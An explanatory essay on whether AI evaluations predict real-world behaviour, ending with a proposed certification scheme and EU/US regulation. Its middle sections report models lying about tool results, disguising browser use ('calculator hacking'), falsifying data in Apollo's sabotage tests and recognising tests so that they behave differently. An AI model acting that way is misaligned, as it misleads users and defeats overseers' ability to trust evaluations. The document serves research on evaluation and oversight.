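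In programming, test scores can be checked directly against useful work, because project maintainers already decide which code changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main programming benchmarks, takes problems from real software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR examined whether maintainers would accept such solutions. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

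The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR had allowed for disagreement among maintainers by having them also review human-written changes that the projects had accepted. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, the reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main job. If an agent scores 60% on the benchmark, a project should therefore expect about 30% of the agent's first attempts to be acceptable, an O:E ratio for successes of about 0.5.

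METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what the agents could do. The agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the change. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure of one half may not apply to current systems. Whatever the current figure, the benchmark measured only whether code passed certain tests, not whether anyone would want to keep it.

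Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. Benchmark scores can therefore be too high or too low, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct them.

### Predicted and observed misbehaviour

The closest counterpart to an O:E ratio comes from forecasts that Williams and colleagues made at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed the model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted how many replacements contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the resulting rates as forecasts. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the observed rates with the forecasts.

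For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations with GPT-5.2 and checked the forecasts against about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
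| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The best result is probably for lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate more than tripled from one model to the next, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. Anyone who assumed the new model would behave like the old one would have missed the increase.

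The worst result was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. It was 21 times as common as predicted. The forecast implied a large fall from the GPT-5.2 rate, but the rate tripled.

The O:E ratio for all 20 kinds combined is 1.18, which is close to 1 but doesn't show the differences between kinds. Twelve kinds were more common than predicted and seven were less common. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for this and earlier models. By comparison, the prediction interval for the COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts ran from about a quarter to nearly twice the predicted number of deaths.

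A forecast is worth the effort only if it beats simpler methods, the simplest of which is to assume that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Calculated from the published rates, this method's median error is also about 1.5 for GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues' formal test found no overall advantage for the simulation. However, the simulation came closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most wants to know about these changes, but can't tell beforehand which rates will change that much.

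The second method compared with the simulation was OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. But 3 of the difficult prompts' 6 misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on them, so they predicted no change. The gap is much smaller without those 3 cases, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7.

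Williams and colleagues also tried to turn scores on the difficult prompts into real rates. If $x$ is the failure rate on those prompts and $q$ is the rate in use, they fitted

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

separately for each kind of misbehaviour. This is much like recalibrating a risk model with a new intercept and slope, except that they had only three earlier models to fit it to. The results were sometimes very poor. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation was closer for six of the nine kinds that both methods covered.

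The timing of the forecasts weakens this evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March, and those did not clearly beat either rival. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had seen the real outcomes. The figures above come from the April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected some errors in the rival forecasts, so it does not treat the advantage over the difficult prompts as confirmed.

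### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast could be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The first is a change in case mix, and the second is more like measuring blood pressure with a different device. Williams and colleagues separated them by taking GPT-5.4's own conversations and replaying them through GPT-5.4, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest misses, and without it the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

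This is encouraging because a developer can fix a simulation more easily than it can foresee how people will use a product. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median simulation error of only 1.2-fold. But the card also says that OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since then.

Such a change can be large. In April OpenAI expected 56 harassing replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.5. In July it expected 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet reported no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to the new method. A hospital would have the same difficulty if it changed its definition of sepsis between predicting cases and counting them. Developers who want credit for a forecast need to keep using the old measuring procedure until they have checked the forecast.

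Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used it to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public data are thus a usable but weak substitute for ChatGPT, and may work less well for other companies' systems because WildChat's conversations came from earlier ChatGPT models.

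Systems that act through tools are harder to replay. A programming agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

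OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applied this method to 54,218 programming tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. With so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This is good evidence that Astra seriously misbehaves less often than Sol on tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence that it will do so in 0.063% of real tasks, since that rate also depends on the simulator, the monitor and what people ask Astra to do.

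### When a system recognises a test

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and had it classify which came from evaluations. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from ordinary evaluations as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it is very unlikely that the model was relying on anything specific to the replays.

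The usual signs of a test were simple, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file with a name typical of programming tests. A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some evaluations of model behaviour. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 did this in 62% to 76% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

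A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects someone to check, which would make a forecast of misbehaviour too low. It may also act carelessly in a test because it believes nothing real is at stake, which would make the forecast too high.

Developers mostly measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, except in a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use. This suggests that the tests look realistic, but the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

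Realistic tasks reduce test awareness but don't eliminate it. In the replayed programming tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's better ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the tasks where it said it was being tested.

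Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found much higher rates in its own scenarios, where Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model being well aligned.

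Ordinary recalibration can't fix this, because it works only if the difference between behavior in tests and in use is similar across models. If every model behaved 20% better in tests, for example, a developer could learn the difference from past releases and subtract it. Awareness of being tested varies a great deal from one model to the next, as the figures for Astra and Sol show, so a correction learned from one may be wrong for its successor.

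### Whether safety belongs to the model

Williams and colleagues think tests can forecast misbehaviour well if evaluators sample tasks from real use. With a random sample, they argue, how well the tests cover the range of situations depends mostly on how many conversations evaluators replay and whether the grader notices what goes wrong. Their audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, although nobody had thought to write a test for it. Calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, so this is little evidence of how many rarer ones an audit would find.

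Tests that don't use a random sample provide some support for this view. After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks. It built new tests from the failures it had observed, and reports that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the clinical evidence that a risk model works better on people who resemble those it was developed on.

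Other researchers doubt that safety is something a model can have by itself. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a persuasive email. A model asked to write one can't distinguish a user who will send it to customers from one who will use it to steal passwords, because the text may be identical. No test of the model's replies could separate the two uses.

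*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a test supports only a particular claim about particular people in a particular setting, so no system is valid or invalid in general. The paper's example is a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good results on photographs support using the program to detect the disease. Whether a clinic should rely on it to decide who sees a specialist also depends on the clinic's patients, image quality and routines.

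Much of this disagreement depends on whether the outcome is visible in the conversation. Lying about a tool happens in the reply, so a good sample of conversations can show how common it is. Whether a sick person takes the right advice or someone sends a fraudulent email depends on what people do afterwards. The medical study is the clearest example, since the models could produce the right answers but their users still did no better than the control group. Other safeguards can also make harm less common than bad replies from the model. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.5 covered the model alone, and the company expected fewer violations in practice because other parts of ChatGPT would stop some of them.

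The critics are right that nobody can work out a rate of harm from a test of the model, but that doesn't mean such tests predict nothing about use. The forecast for lying about tools would have been useful to OpenAI whatever users did with the replies, because a model that invents results less often is better in almost any setting.

Sampling can miss rare failures, even when they are visible in a reply. OpenAI says its method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet a service with a billion conversations a week would have about 100 such failures each week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and weighting the results to reflect normal use. That could help with rare failures in familiar situations,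 but not with failures that arise only when people use a new ability. Their forecasts covered successive models that people used in similar ways, and they warn against expecting the same accuracy after a sudden change in what a model can do.

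## Certifying an AI system for stated uses

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to public benefits offices. The assistant answers claimants' questions and updates their records, and it fails if it gives wrong advice or makes a wrong change. In the company's test, 95% of the requests were routine, such as a change of address, and 5% were hard, such as a claim with missing documents. The assistant failed on 0.1% of the routine requests and 4% of the hard ones, so its overall failure rate was

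$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 4\% = 0.295\%$$

An office that deals mostly with disability claims is thinking of using the assistant. About 30% of its requests are hard, so it should expect a failure rate of

$$0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.30 \times 4\% = 1.27\%$$

This is more than four times the tested rate for the same assistant. If the office handles 50,000 requests a month, it will get about 635 failures instead of the 148 that the company's figure implies. A regulator that certified the assistant as 99.7% reliable would mislead this office, even though the figure is correct for the test.

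### When reweighting works

The second calculation reweights the test results to fit the new office. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of the office's requests that are of kind $k$, $r_k$ the failure rate for that kind in the test, and $r^*_k$ the failure rate for that kind at the office. The true rate differs from the reweighted forecast by

$$\sum_k \pi_k (r^*_k - r_k)$$

Unless errors in different kinds happen to cancel out, this is zero only if the rate within each kind stays the same.

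That rate can change because each kind of request is a mixture. Suppose a fifth of the hard requests in the test were disputed claims, on which the assistant failed 12% of the time, and the rest were requests with missing documents, on which it failed 2% of the time. Together these give the 4% failure rate on hard requests in the test. If 60% of the disability office's hard requests are disputed claims, the assistant's failure rate there is 8% on hard requests and about 2.5% overall, nearly double the forecast.

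Putting disputed claims in their own category would fix this. But finer categories would not help if the office's old record system gave the assistant incomplete data, because the same request would then fail more often at the office than in the original test, and only a test at the office could show this.

The forecast also depends on how many hard requests the company tested. In a test of 20,000 requests, only 1,000 would be hard, and 40 of those would fail. The true failure rate on hard requests could plausibly be from 2.9% to 5.4%, which puts the disability office's overall rate between about 0.9% and 1.7%. Testing 10,000 requests of each kind would take the same effort and narrow the range for the overall rate to about 1.1% to 1.4%. Evaluators should therefore test more hard requests than ordinary use contains, then weight the results to match ordinary use.

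### What a test with no failures shows

If a system fails at a rate $p$, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, but it applies only to the mix of requests in the test. At the company's mix, 3,000 trials include only 150 hard requests, and a perfect result on 150 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. The disability office's overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.6%, six times the 0.1% bound.

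The trials also have to be independent. If they consist of 300 requests, each reworded ten times, and the rewordings of a request nearly always succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials and the bound is closer to 1%. The formula holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, finding no failures in 3,000 trials shows only that the rate is below about 0.2%.

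### Writing the certificate

An evaluator should start by writing down a claim that a test could prove wrong. For the benefits assistant, it might look like this:

| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong advice or a wrong change in no more than 1.5% of requests |
| Tasks | Questions about claims, and changes to addresses, income and payment dates, but not appeals |
| Users | Claimants at offices where no more than 35% of requests are hard |
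| Language | English |
| System | One named model version with fixed instructions |
| Tools | The assistant can read and update records but cannot stop a payment |
| Evidence | Failure rates for each kind of request and each office, with sample sizes |

The 1.5% limit is an absolute rate, chosen before the test. A regulator might choose it because clerks make mistakes in about 2% of cases. Showing that the assistant fails less often than the previous version would not be enough, because both could be unacceptable.

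The 35% limit follows from the test results. If a share $h$ of an office's requests is hard, its expected failure rate is 0.1% plus 3.9% times $h$, which reaches 1.5% when $h$ is about 36%. An office can estimate its own $h$ before it buys the system by sorting a sample of its past requests into hard and easy ones.

The evaluator then needs a description of expected use to sample tests from. The office's records are the best source, but a sample from one quiet month would miss the annual renewal of claims. People may also ask an assistant things they would never ask a clerk, so the description stays provisional until they start using the system.

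### Several offices, then a release in stages

Suppose the evaluator tests the assistant on 2,000 requests from each of six offices, and the failure rates are 0.4%, 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 3.0%. The average is 1.2%, which meets the limit, but one office's rate is twice the limit. The prediction interval for a seventh office runs from about 0.2% to about 6%.

Half of the requests at the worst office were in Spanish. The assistant failed on 5% of those and 1% of the English ones. The evaluator could therefore certify the assistant for English requests and require a separate test for Spanish. That test should include another office with Spanish-speaking claimants, because the evaluator identified language as the explanation only after seeing the results.

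The office can then release the assistant in stages. At first it runs silently alongside the clerks. Next it drafts replies and changes that a clerk must approve, and later it handles routine requests alone. It takes on hard requests only if its failure rate has stayed within the limit at every earlier stage.

After that, the office needs a monitoring rule it can sustain. For example, clerks could grade a random 1,000 requests each month and pause the assistant if they find 24 or more failures. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm about one month in 50. If the rate rose to 3%, clerks would detect the increase within a month almost nine times out of ten. The office can also track the share of hard requests every day without waiting for grading.

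The certificate should name the changes that end or suspend it, and what the evaluator has to repeat after each one:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | The full test, before anyone uses the changed system |
| New language or group of users | A local test with those users |
| Hard requests rise above 35% | The forecast, and a local test if the new rate might exceed the limit |
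| New benefit rules | The test set itself, because some of its correct answers are now wrong |

A new version needs a new test, but the evaluator can replay the saved requests and have the results graded within days.

### What regulators require now

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring (Annex III) and systems in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also take into account the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use.

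However, this part of the Act concerns the data used in a test, not the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to meet the requirement about settings. A provider could therefore meet that requirement even if the system did badly on the test data. The Act separately requires accuracy, but Article 10 doesn't require providers to report how much accuracy varies between places.

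The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, collecting and analysing performance data "actively and systematically" throughout a system's lifetime. *Recital 155* explains that this should let them correct problems in time, including in systems that go on learning after release. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. That leaves a gap in criminal justice, where arrest records already make it hard to tell whether a tool is accurate.

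The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and set 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published by then. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. Providers preparing now therefore have no official method for showing that their data suit a particular setting.

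The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a provider that puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The regulation's explanation mentions only design changes, but the benefits assistant's failure rate rose fourfold without one, because the requests were different.

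Most providers of Annex III systems will also assess their own systems. According to the European Union, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems in that annex.

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose systemic risk, but not the systems that other companies build from them. Under a template that METR (2025) drew up from the code, developers commit to standards of internal validity, external validity (the degree to which a result holds outside the test) and reproducibility in their evaluations. The code also requires methods that match "the model's expected use context", as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

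These are sensible aims, but they leave developers to decide how to show that a result holds elsewhere. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects possible practices for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation. Developers may comply with the Act without following the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules only since 2 August 2026. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give developers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

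In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Mukundan and colleagues describe the relevant part, MEASURE 2.5, on demonstrating that a system is valid and reliable before deployment. It advises organisations to write down their assumptions, consult experts in the field, and respond when someone uses the system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

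US law on medical devices deals with updates more directly. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes changes the manufacturer expects to make, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. An AI certificate could work the same way, with an agreed test that each new version has to pass. This suits expected updates to a known use, but a plan can't cover users or abilities that nobody foresaw.

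Regulators differ in what they accept from abroad. For its strictest approval route, the FDA allows an application based only on foreign clinical data if, among other conditions, the data apply to the US population and US medical practice. This is a transportability requirement, although the FDA's rules don't use that word.

The EU's rule is about who does the assessment. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows an assessment body from another country to certify systems for the EU market if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. Recital 127 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, favours mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is based. Such recognition is reasonable if the assessor tested the system for European use. A competent assessor in Singapore can do that, but an agreement between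 governments would not make a result for users in Singapore evidence about users in Portugal.

### Proposals from 2026

Some recent proposals would fill in parts of the procedure that these rules leave open. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes context specification, a way to decide what to measure. In its example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants an AI tool to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The people involved say what matters to them, such as whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline staff. The evaluation team turns each concern into something it can observe, then notes whether testing the tool's output would be enough or someone would have to watch the tool in use.

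For the benefits assistant, this process might reveal the risk that clerks will stop checking the assistant's drafts, which the sample certificate leaves out. The approval stage would then be much less protective than it looks. But context specification only produces a list of things to measure, so the system must still be tested.

In automated driving, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends a vehicle to drive itself, such as certain roads, weather and traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a safety result covers only the domain in which the vehicle was driving, and that extending it beyond that domain requires further evidence. The limits on language, tasks and hard requests in the sample certificate likewise define where the benefits assistant's results apply.

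This idea works best for systems with a narrow job. A vehicle can stop at the edge of its mapped area, but a general chatbot often can't detect that a question is unlike anything in its tests. Mukundan and colleagues similarly think evaluators may be able to describe the expected inputs for a bounded workflow, but can't determine from past conversations alone what users will ask next. They also point out that a limit written only in technical documents may have little effect. The benefits office should therefore use software to send requests in Spanish to a clerk, rather than rely only on instructions in a manual to use English.

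Lin and colleagues focus mainly on the misuse of monitoring data. California required companies testing automated vehicles to report disengagements, when automated driving ends and a person takes over. Companies tested on different routes and in different conditions, so the one with the fewest disengagements per mile did not necessarily have the safest vehicle. National crash reports don't include the miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.

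The same mistake is easy to make with AI systems. An assistant with 60 reported errors may be more reliable than one with 20 if it handled ten times as many requests. Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation contract, in which evaluators state the outcome, amount of use, conditions, data collection method and comparison system before they draw conclusions. This would be useful in any monitoring plan, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since the company running a system usually has the best data on how much people use it and where it fails.

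The Validity Case, proposed by Mukundan and colleagues, comes closest to a full certificate because it specifies what should happen when the evidence falls short:

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Rewrite or withdraw it before anyone relies on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Collect more, narrow the use, or don't rely on it |
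| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, with restrictions and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

Suppose an employer wants to certify a hiring tool that predicts whether someone will stay in a job for a year. The tool did well on past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, because nobody has measured diligence. The employer also couldn't use the tool to reject applicants automatically, because its evidence covers only people the employer had already hired. Courts have a similar problem when they see outcomes only for the people they release.

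It also seems right that, under the proposal, the provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and the organisation using it has to justify its use locally. But Mukundan and colleagues set no universal accuracy threshold, so two assessors could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves decisions, and that a completed template does not provide assurance by itself.

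All of this depends on evaluators publishing enough detail for others to use. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines information about a benchmark, the model and how the test was run into one record. They applied it to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

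These figures suggest that an office usually can't find out whether a published test resembled its own use. Evaluation cards would make the missing details visible, and they could show results for each part of a benchmark as well as the total. The benefits office needs this breakdown because it can't reweight a single figure of 0.295%. But a complete card can still describe a test of the wrong tasks or users.

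### Objections to local testing

Businesses complain that such requirements cost too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The European Union accepts that the burden has been heavier than expected and falls hard on small firms, but attributes much of it to missing standards and late national preparations. A short list of required tests might therefore cost providers less than a vague duty that each must interpret with lawyers.

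The time needed for testing is easier to estimate. If grading a request takes two minutes, the test at six offices takes 400 hours and the monthly check takes about 33. An office with 50,000 requests a month could reasonably spend this time to find out whether it will have 148 failures or 635. The same effort would be wasted on an assistant that suggests email subject lines, so a regulator should require it only where failures do real harm.

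Small offices may never see enough failures to estimate their failure rate precisely. At a rate of 1.27%, an office with 300 requests a month would see about four failures a month, and it would need years of data for a precise figure. But it can still make a rough estimate by sorting 200 past requests into routine and hard. If 30% are hard, the true share of hard requests is probably between 24% and 36%, which puts the expected failure rate between about 1.0% and 1.5%.

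This check relies on other offices' failure rates for each kind of request. The provider should pay to measure those rates because it can spread the cost over all its customers. Mukundan and colleagues accept shared evidence as a way to avoid duplication, but not as a replacement for local justification. A small office can also have a clerk approve every change for longer, since 300 requests a month is about 14 each working day.

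Some harms are too rare for even a large office to count. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, an evaluator would need about three million independent trials without a failure. The small office would take more than 800 years to collect that many. Automated driving has the same problem. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes.

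Pooling reports from every office would help if each office also reported how many requests it handled. Evaluators can also count near misses, which are more common, but they have to show that near misses are correlated with real harm. Removing the system's ability to cause the harm is often easier. Under its certificate, the benefits assistant can't stop a payment, so nobody has to estimate how often it would stop one wrongly. A clerk could still stop a payment because of the assistant's bad advice, so the certificate also covers advice.

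For the most severe harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to find out what a determined and skilled person could get from the model. Waiting for outcomes is unacceptable, and sampling ordinary use is the wrong method because almost no ordinary user asks for such help. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU code requires methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and that reduce the risk of missing something the model can do.

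If serious attempts to bring out a dangerous ability in a model fail, that result may transfer to a new setting better than a failure rate does, because it doesn't depend on how many people ask for dangerous help. It may no longer hold once someone gives the model new tools or trains it further. If the model does have the ability, safety depends on safeguards such as refusals and monitoring, and no local record of outcomes can show in advance that they are good enough.

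Refusing broad release on this basis could withhold a useful system because of a harm that might never happen, which is a good reason to consider limited access for vetted users before refusing altogether. A benefits office can learn from a staged release because it can repay someone whose claim went wrong. But if the first failure could kill thousands of people, the regulator has to decide from tests and judgement before anyone uses the system.
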